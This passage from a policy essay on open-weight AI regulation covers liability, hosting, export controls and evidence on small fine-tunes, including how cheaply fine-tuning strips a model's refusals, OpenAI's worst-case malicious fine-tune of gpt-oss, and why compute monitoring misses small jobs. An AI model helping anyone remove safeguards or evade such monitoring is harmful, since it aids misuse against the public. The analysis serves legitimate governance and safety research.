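where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would have prevented and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing and filtering cost $5 million and reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $50 million, so a careful developer would pay. If they reduce it by one in a hundred thousand, the saving is only $500,000 and the developer may skip them. The formula is simple enough, but nobody has a good estimate of P for a model that no one has released before.

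Courts also ask whether a stranger's crime breaks the link between the careless act and the harm. They are less likely to find that it does if the crime was foreseeable. A developer could fairly say that it did not foresee an unusual new ability, but it could hardly say that about strangers removing the model's refusals, which happens routinely.

Lawmakers have divided the responsibility differently. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that small fine-tunes of its largest models didn't cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, puts more responsibility on the modifier. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the new version. The directive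 treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury and property damage, so a hospital that loses its files could not claim under it.

Strict liability, under which the developer pays for damage no matter how careful it was, would come close to a ban on open weights. A developer that gives away a model's weights can't charge users for the risk or close the accounts of people who misuse the model, as a company that rents out access can. If 80 of 80,000 derivatives each caused $1 million of damage, the developer would owe $80 million for a product that earned it nothing directly. A negligence rule is easier to defend because liability would depend on the decision to release the model and the precautions taken beforehand. A developer that had tested the most dangerous version it could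 make, filtered the training data and found little danger would owe nothing for what a stranger later did with the model.

### Hosting sites and borders

Most people who want an open model get it from a handful of websites, which gives governments another place to intervene. A law could require a site to record who uploads a model and which base model it came from, and to remove the upload after a valid complaint. Checking the files is harder. A site can recognise an exact copy by computing a short fingerprint of the file, but the fingerprint changes completely if the uploader alters a single weight.

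Models removed from one site tend to reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removal still has some effect, because each move loses casual users who may not follow the models to a new site, but determined users will.

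Export controls are meant to keep technology from particular countries, so they work poorly for files that anyone can download. American rules generally do not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but they applied only to closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped them. To apply export controls to open weights, a government would have to treat publishing them as an export and require a licence for it.

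The United States tried that with encryption software. In the 1990s officials told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, that he would need an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

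The judges in those cases relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. No one reads 100 billion numbers, so the rulings give weaker support than they seem to for opponents of licensing, who can argue that publishing weights is no different from publishing code. In 2001 a third appeal court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for copying DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did. On that reasoning, a narrow rule against releasing models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would have a decent chance of surviving in court, but a rule that required a licence for every open model would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

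### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, mainly because the best ones came from China. Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits, which Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed. According to Slater's summary in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), the signatories argued that open weights widen access, give users more control and contribute to security, and asked policymakers to address real risks with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

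Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, quotes the economic part of the case. When many organisations can adapt advanced models, they compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, which lowers prices and spreads the benefits. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for example, does not have to send patient records to anybody. Nvidia's interest in selling chips to anyone who wants to run a model doesn't make the argument wrong.

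The letter's arguments about competition and control over data support open models in general, but they don't show that a developer should publish a particular model after its own staff have found that a cheap fine-tune makes it dangerous. The signatories' request for targeted measures leaves room for a test of whether a model carries this risk.

OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become news. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban on open weights, but Masnick rejects that assurance, arguing that the restrictions Anthropic favours would "ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic also had a grievance against the Chinese company Alibaba. In a June letter to a Senate committee, it had accused Alibaba of the largest known "distillation attack" on its models, meaning the use of their answers to train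 a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such copying theft and threatened sanctions. Masnick replies that distillation is a way of learning from what others have published, much as Anthropic's own models learned from books.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if open ones became scarcer, and its critics can fairly point that out. But a company with no commercial interest could also have declined to sign a general defence of publishing models if it thought that some future model would be too dangerous to publish.

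The most practical objection is that Congress can't require Chinese laboratories to test the worst fine-tuned version of a model before releasing it, and the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen are open and popular. Congress could punish American companies for hosting the weights, but someone who wants a base model for a crime would download it from abroad. Masnick argues that restrictions would therefore lead the world to build on Chinese models instead of American ones, with no gain in safety.

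This is a strong argument against a national ban on models that foreign laboratories already match, but a weaker one for models ahead of anything they have published. If American companies hold back the weights of a model that nobody else can equal for a year, defenders get a year to repair software and prepare for models that capable. The rule would need regular revision, because a restriction stops being useful once an equally capable foreign model is available. An agreement with China could keep the restriction useful for longer, though Chinese developers would have to give up the openness that has won them many of their users.

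It is also unfair to hold one person responsible for another's acts. Slater complains that lawmakers too often imagine a single company that builds a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. An open-source project may have hundreds of contributors and no customers. It could not monitor how people use its model, but it could test the model before publishing it, although a volunteer project might struggle to pay for the tests. Slater reports that open-source developers in California explained such problems to legislators and won changes to recent bills that kept the bills' safety aims intact.

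### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another way to spare small developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) suggests regulating companies instead of models, for example companies that spend $1 billion or more a year on AI research and development. A covered company's duties would apply to its conduct as a whole, including how it protects its weights, tests its models and uses them internally. It could not escape these duties by dividing a training run into pieces, because they would not depend on any single run.

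The FRONTIER Act goes some way in this direction. Its requirements rise with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, and the regulator could raise the Act's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* counts money for fine-tuning and modification toward the spending threshold, so a large company couldn't stay under that threshold by starting from somebody else's model and calling all its own work fine-tuning. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the security of their weights and how they decide to deploy a model.

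Someone who spends $42 on a fine-tune would have no duties under such a law, and neither would the hospital or the 3D-printing company. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as an advantage, since regulators can supervise a dozen companies properly but not 80,000 modifiers. However, a small laboratory that trained efficiently, or learned from a larger company's model, could publish powerful weights without becoming a covered company. DeepSeek's reported direct costs for V3 were less than a hundredth of the suggested threshold, though its total spending was certainly higher. A rule about release would need a second trigger for such cases, based on the model.

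## How much ability a small fine-tune can add

Rules aimed at companies that spend $1 billion a year don't cover a $42 fine-tune. That is a serious gap if so little training can make a model much more dangerous, and sensible otherwise. Published experiments seem to support both views, partly because researchers mean different things by "adding ability".

Suppose the example model solves 5 percent of a set of network-intrusion problems before the small fine-tune and 60 percent after it. The training may have drawn out ability the model already had, removed its refusals, or taught it something new, such as how a program not covered in its pre-training data works.

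Testing the original model many times on the same problem helps show whether a fine-tune drew out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries (1 - 0.95^64). If the original model fails thousands of times without refusing, the fine-tune has probably taught it something. But many papers report only scores from before and after fine-tuning, so readers have to infer the cause from other evidence.

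### Measuring gains in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be more or less impressive than a ten-point gain on a biology test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C' / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C' is the compute a similar model would have needed to score as well without the improvement. If a fine-tuned model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an ordinary one trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

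Davidson and colleagues used only other people's published results, looking for cases where a smaller, improved model beat a larger, ordinary one. One was Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the base model took 1.5 x 10^22 FLOP, and the fine-tune took about 10^19, a sixth of the compute in the example fine-tune. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 x 10^23 FLOP to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 3.1 x 10^23 / 1.5 x 10^22, or about 20. Toolformer got no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

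| Fine-tune | Purpose | Share of pre-training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answering questions with a web browser | 0.01% | About 13 |
| Self-made coding puzzles | Programming | 0.04% | Over 22 |
| Toolformer | Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | 0.1% | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation |
| InstructGPT | Following instructions | 0.3% | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests |
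| Orca | Imitating a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 |
| Minerva | Mathematics and science | 10% | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on the hardest |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. The example fine-tune uses 0.001 percent. Davidson and colleagues found one case with a share that small. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, then used it to pick the best of many answers. The gain was about 8 compared with a model that had learned to judge only final answers. But good data for a fine-tune like this can cost far more than the computing. People first had to label 800,000 steps by hand, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

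The largest figures in the table are misleading. Making GPT-3 bigger hardly improves its ability to follow instructions unless it is also trained to follow them, so the 3,900 mostly reflects how poorly more pre-training teaches this skill. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their method does best. When Davidson and colleagues used data from a different family of models to re-estimate the gain from asking a model to reason step by step, it fell from about 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, while an eighth gave no usable figure. They don't have much confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together show that cheap improvements can match the gain from roughly 10 to 100 times as much pre-training.

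Heim and Koessler cite this research for their view that post-training is unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" of larger training runs. Davidson and colleagues only suspect that returns diminish when developers combine several techniques, and say nobody has enough data to know where the ceiling is. GPT-3 took about 3 x 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4, by a common estimate, 2 x 10^25, which is roughly 65 times as much. The 5- to 20-fold gains in Davidson and colleagues' figures fall well short of that, so Heim and Koessler are probably right about general ability. On hard mathematics, however, Minerva's fine-tune improved results as much as a whole new generation would.

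Heim and Koessler also point out that some of these techniques work better on larger models, so post-training may not change which models are ahead. That ranking matters to a company comparing its product with a rival's, but a cap is supposed to keep models below some dangerous level of ability, and a model that reaches that level is just as dangerous when others are further ahead.

The best evidence of a broad gain from little compute comes from UL2R, a training method that uses 0.1 to 1 percent of pre-training compute, according to a footnote by Pistillo and Villalobos. Google researchers took PaLM, a model trained to predict the next word, and trained it a little longer on tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that this improved PaLM on commonsense reasoning, factual questions and tests in several languages.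 For the largest version, with 540 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the method saved about 4.4 million hours on Google's own chips. That is more than half of the 7.4 million hours that Davidson and colleagues estimate for PaLM's pre-training, so the compute-equivalent gain was roughly 2.

A gain of 2 is smaller than most in the table, but it applied to many subjects at once, which suggests that a small fine-tune can change general ability. The researchers used no new sources of text, so UL2R probably helped PaLM make better use of what it had already learned. PaLM was also trained on too little data for its size, which may have left more room for improvement than newer models have.

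### A thousand worked examples

The most striking result from a fine-tune as small as the example came in January 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary models could already solve, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas.

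They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number of chips that the treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. That is about seven chip-hours, or 2.5 x 10^19 FLOP at peak speed, less than half the compute of the example fine-tune. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

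On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. The exam has only 30 problems, so that means 15 correct answers instead of 8. On a larger set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 84.0 to 92.6 percent. When Muennighoff and colleagues also made the model keep thinking each time it tried to stop, it solved two more AIME problems. (Extra computation at run time is a parallel gap in training caps, which don't count it.)

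Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the fine-tune "just activates it". Their data partly support this. Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 worked answers were correct, by their own automatic grading, so the model can hardly have learned much mathematics from them. It seems to have learned to work through a problem slowly and check its steps. Adding the other 58,000 examples increased training from 7 to 394 chip-hours but raised the AIME score only to 53.3 percent, which is one more problem solved.

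The choice of examples mattered more. Fine-tuning on a thousand picked at random from the well-formatted examples gave 36.7 percent. Someone repeating this in a forbidden subject would therefore need a good teacher and hard, varied questions, and might need an expert to choose the questions.

Muennighoff and colleagues also ran the original Qwen model up to 64 times on each problem and took its most common answer, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned version. A user therefore couldn't have got the same result just by asking the original model repeatedly and counting its answers. This doesn't prove that the fine-tune created an ability, because the original model might already reach the correct answer in 5 percent of attempts, and that answer would lose the vote.

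*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) questions Muennighoff and colleagues' separate finding that accuracy rises steadily with thinking time. The paper found the same pattern in models that hadn't been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Most or all of it came from cutting the model off early, which lowers the score when thinking time is short. The criticism doesn't affect the rise from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, because Muennighoff and colleagues measured that without controlling the thinking time.

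### Copying from a stronger model

Because Gemini had written the answers, s1 was also a small case of distillation, with Gemini as the teacher and Qwen as the student. Other developers did the same with more examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected the scores below. All the students are Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Worked examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
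|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

Training s1 on 1,000 examples added 23 points on AIME, about the same as the gap between s1 and the model trained on 800,000 examples. The teacher model also seems to matter. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Sky-T1 learned from QwQ, which scores 50.0 percent on AIME, while Bespoke-32B learned from R1, which scores 79.8 percent.

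Students picked up reasoning more easily than knowledge. With 800,000 examples, the student closed about 86 percent of the gap between Qwen and R1 on AIME, but only 58 percent on GPQA, where knowing a lot of science helps. It also scored 28 points higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME and 11 points lower on GPQA. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, a small fine-tune should do more for someone who needs a model to plan than for someone who needs it to know obscure facts.

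Training on 800,000 examples is not a very small job. At the rate Muennighoff and colleagues report for their 59,000 examples, it would take about 5,300 H100-hours, or two weeks on 16 chips. If the chips run at half their peak speed, that is just under 10^22 FLOP, about the amount the treaty would allow without approval.

Pistillo and Villalobos collected other cases in which distillation saved compute. Orca, with 13 billion parameters, took about a tenth of the compute of its teacher, ChatGPT, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of its teacher's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about ten times when they apply compute thresholds to distilled models. Davidson and colleagues note, however, that Orca's method needs a better model to learn from, so it can't improve the best model in existence.

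### Removing refusals

A fine-tune needs very little compute to remove refusals, and it doesn't have to add any ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users wouldn't have the skill or motive to do this, but determined criminals might.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) agrees that removing safeguards takes negligible computing, less than any threshold regulators would set for a significant modification. It still argues against restricting open models on these grounds, because researchers also removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. This shows that keeping weights closed isn't enough to prevent the removal of safeguards. But OpenAI could inspect customers' data, test the modified model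 and close accounts, and nobody can do these things for a model running on a stranger's computer.

The compute-equivalent gain can't measure the effect of fine-tuning away a model's refusals. A model that refuses every question on a test scores zero, and it would still score zero with a hundred times the training compute if it kept refusing. No amount of extra pre-training would match the fine-tune, so C' doesn't exist. The harm depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grew with model size.

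Some developers release models that attackers can misuse without fine-tuning them. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on attacking computer systems and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the computer-security test on it. Monitoring fine-tunes would do nothing to stop people from misusing GLM-5.2 as released.

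### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI has run the most thorough public attempt to make an open model dangerous, using its own gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished version of the model and trained it to do as well as possible at biology and at breaking into computers. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $1 million buys about 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 24,000 times the compute of the example fine-tune and more than a quarter of the compute used to train gpt-oss.

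Wallace and colleagues first reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, with no loss on a general science test. For biology, they then trained it further with a web browser and data on relevant skills. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The modified model scored above 20 percent, which OpenAI uses as an approximate expert level. It stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had made training data for that weakness.

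SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

The training for computer intrusion achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained models on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into something to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, the score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, which take more steps, no model completed a task without hints. None of the several other methods they tried added more than four percentage points.

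The model had never refused the intrusion tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on intrusion alone added little.

Muennighoff and colleagues gained far more in mathematics for a few tens of dollars, probably because of the model they started from. Qwen2.5 had little training in long reasoning, so 1,000 examples could bring out a lot of latent ability. OpenAI had already brought out most of gpt-oss's ability. As developers do more post-training before release, an outsider's small fine-tune should add less.

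OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the modified model didn't reach its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues admit that their dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

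### Open models since gpt-oss

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there is no other known case of a developer reporting such fine-tuning tests before releasing a frontier open-weight model. The paper adds that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and settings, so a tester who tries one version may miss a worse one.

The British and American governments' AI institutes published a joint assessment of the open Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If small fine-tunes mostly draw out ability the base model already has, testing the base model this way is a good guide to what it could do after one.

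The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model, on biology and computer-security tasks. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

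### Teaching what the base model never saw

The best test of whether a fine-tune can teach a model something new is to use a model whose developers tried to filter that subject out of its training data. Attempts to train the subject back into O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models largely failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this result in favour of filtering.

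Data filtering has held up less well in specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in October 2026 that filtering protein models' training data removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains why: if the missing data are public and the weights are open, someone can train the model on them. Filtering therefore delays such a person but does not stop them.

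Some of this gain may still come from drawing out ability the model already had. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests on models such as Evo 2, whose developers had left the genomes of many viruses out of the training data. Researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. A model trained on the genomes of thousands of related organisms can presumably infer part of what its developers removed.

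A general cap would do little about specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler put their training compute at about a hundredth of that for general models. A hundredth of the example model's compute would be 6 x 10^22 FLOP, far below even a 10^24 cap. President Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds make sense, because researchers know much less about how these models improve with compute than they do about general models.

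### Reinforcement learning

Results from reinforcement learning are the main evidence that post-training does more than draw out abilities a model gained in pre-training. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised its V3 base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities. A group at Tsinghua University found that base models, given enough tries, solved at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning. A team at Nvidia later found that longer training let a model solve some problems that the base model never solved.

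Either way, R1's post-training was much larger than a small fine-tune. If V3 took 3 x 10^24 FLOP and post-training made up 20 percent of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues reported, the post-training took about 7 x 10^23 FLOP. That is seven times the treaty's limit for modifications and more than 10,000 times the example fine-tune. xAI said in 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. A cap that counted only pre-training would miss much of the training developers now use to make such models.

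Copying the result takes much less compute. By the estimate above, passing much of R1's reasoning ability to a Qwen model took about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the compute used in R1's post-training. A small fine-tune can therefore spread an ability that only a large run could have created. The teacher model doesn't need open weights, since Muennighoff and colleagues got their examples by sending questions to Gemini.

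### What this means for a cap

If a fine-tune mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, the prohibited ability comes from the earlier large run, and the fine-tune's compute is a poor measure of the danger. The same $42 buys more ability each time somebody publishes a stronger base model. A cap on large runs, including reinforcement learning, restricts the training that produces most of the ability, while a limit on small fine-tunes applies only after the ability exists.

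A good fine-tune could more than make up for an open model's lag behind closed ones in one subject, though not across all subjects. The *Singapore Consensus* puts that lag at only several months. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth.

A cap would stop the supply of stronger base models, but people would keep finding better ways to use the old ones. Davidson and colleagues expect further gains from better training data, more tools and better programs for running models as agents. Regulators who set a cap by testing today's models would need the safety margin that Heim and Koessler propose, but a tenfold margin would not cover the larger gains in narrow subjects.

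## Whether a small fine-tune can be detected before use

A safety margin can't cover every gain in a narrow subject, so a government that wants to stop dangerous fine-tunes before they are used has to detect them while someone is preparing, running or sharing them. It can look for the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. Companies that rent out chips, fine-tune models for customers or host files can also check what their users do. Researchers designed most of these methods to find training runs many thousands of times larger than the example fine-tune.

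### Sixteen chips for an hour

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. It requires larger groups to be housed in declared facilities, where inspectors may measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun jobs to check that the operator described them honestly.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many. They also think chips get harder to find as the permitted group shrinks. They expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect even the limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, though they accept that it might have to fall to 8.

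The timing estimates assume that the chips run 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed, which equals their peak speed for 16-bit calculations.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Example fine-tune | 6 x 10^19 | 63 minutes |
| Treaty's reporting line | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Treaty's limit on modifying existing models | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Treaty's cap on training | 10^24 | 2 years |

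Someone using these chips to break the training cap would have to run them for two years without a neighbour, an employee or a chip dealer mentioning it. The example fine-tune would take an hour. Inspectors who made one unannounced visit a week would have about a 0.6 percent chance of arriving during a given one-hour job, and the same chips could run more than 8,000 such jobs in a year. The chip limit can therefore restrict the size of a secret modification, but it does almost nothing to prevent small ones.

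The 16-chip limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two, and less than one after three. It would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they would restrict research into better training methods.

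### Looking for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the limit falls, because inspectors can check known chips one at a time and only a few companies make new ones. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s.

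A data centre with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The 10,000-chip threshold for detection is based mainly on one public test, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres, but a fine-tune on sixteen chips uses 625 times fewer chips than that threshold.

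Electricity records don't help either. Sixteen H100s with their supporting equipment draw about 16 kilowatts, so the example fine-tune uses roughly as much electricity as an American home does in half a day. Even a data centre drawing 100 kilowatts is hard to tell apart from millions of American businesses. To look for jobs as small as the example, officials would have to search hourly readings from homes and shops. Most of the matches would be ovens and car chargers, and the readings would also reveal when people are out or asleep.

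*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, which gives other countries a chance to notice a large project. Someone fine-tuning a model on chips they already own doesn't have to build anything, so there is no construction to notice.

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, six would use satellites, and five would monitor power consumption. Aguirre's proposal and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measures for finding hidden facilities. None of the 34 kinds of policy they compared targets fine-tuning services or model-sharing sites. On paper, *A Narrow Path* comes closest to covering small fine-tunes. It would require a licence for any modification that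 increases a model's capability, regardless of compute, but officials would still need a way to find out about unlicensed modifications.

### Following the chips

Governments can also start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for 62,500 groups of 16 chips.

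The draft treaty asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100 or equivalent, so that they notice when someone is assembling a larger group, but it doesn't require every chip to be registered. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes stricter controls. New chips would work only if they securely reported their location, and governments would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips from cloud companies.

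Location reports would help inspectors find a hidden data centre, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is doing. Sixteen chips in a university laboratory would send the same report before, during and after a dangerous fine-tune. Limiting small chip sales would do more, because the fine-tuning would move to a company that keeps records. But the limits would burden lawful users, such as a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patient records in the building, or academics who need to open up the machine and measure it. They also wouldn't affect chips that people already own.

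### Cloud customers

A cloud company is much better placed to notice a small job, because it bills for every hour. If someone rents 16 H100s for an evening, the company has their payment details and a record of how busy the chips were. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such records, most of which they already hold, to recognise large-scale training and estimate how much compute it used. It proposes this for the few customers working at the frontier, whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Applying it to $42 jobs would mean keeping files on a great many ordinary customers.

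Methods for recognising training have improved since then. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports experiments on a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. Using five-second samples of the chip's power draw, software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model, and computing unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, and an improved detector still caught it at least 99 percent of the time for three of them.

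If the method works outside the laboratory, it can detect even a training job on a single chip. But someone has to attach a probe to the chip's power supply, so inspectors can use it only on chips they already know about and can reach. The power reading would also show only that a model is being trained, not whether it is learning a hospital's terminology or how to break into networks.

To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to look at the data. Heim and colleagues wrote that providers could not verify what a customer trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data. Researchers hope to avoid the need for such access with confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's work from the company that owns the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could then prove that they had used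 or avoided particular datasets without revealing anything else. The hospital could clear itself this way, but regulators would first need a list of forbidden datasets, and that list would miss newly written examples.

None of this applies to people who own their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that billing records stay with each provider and don't cover machines on a customer's own premises.

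### Fine-tuning services run by developers

A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers can inspect every job, however small, but judging which jobs are harmful is harder.

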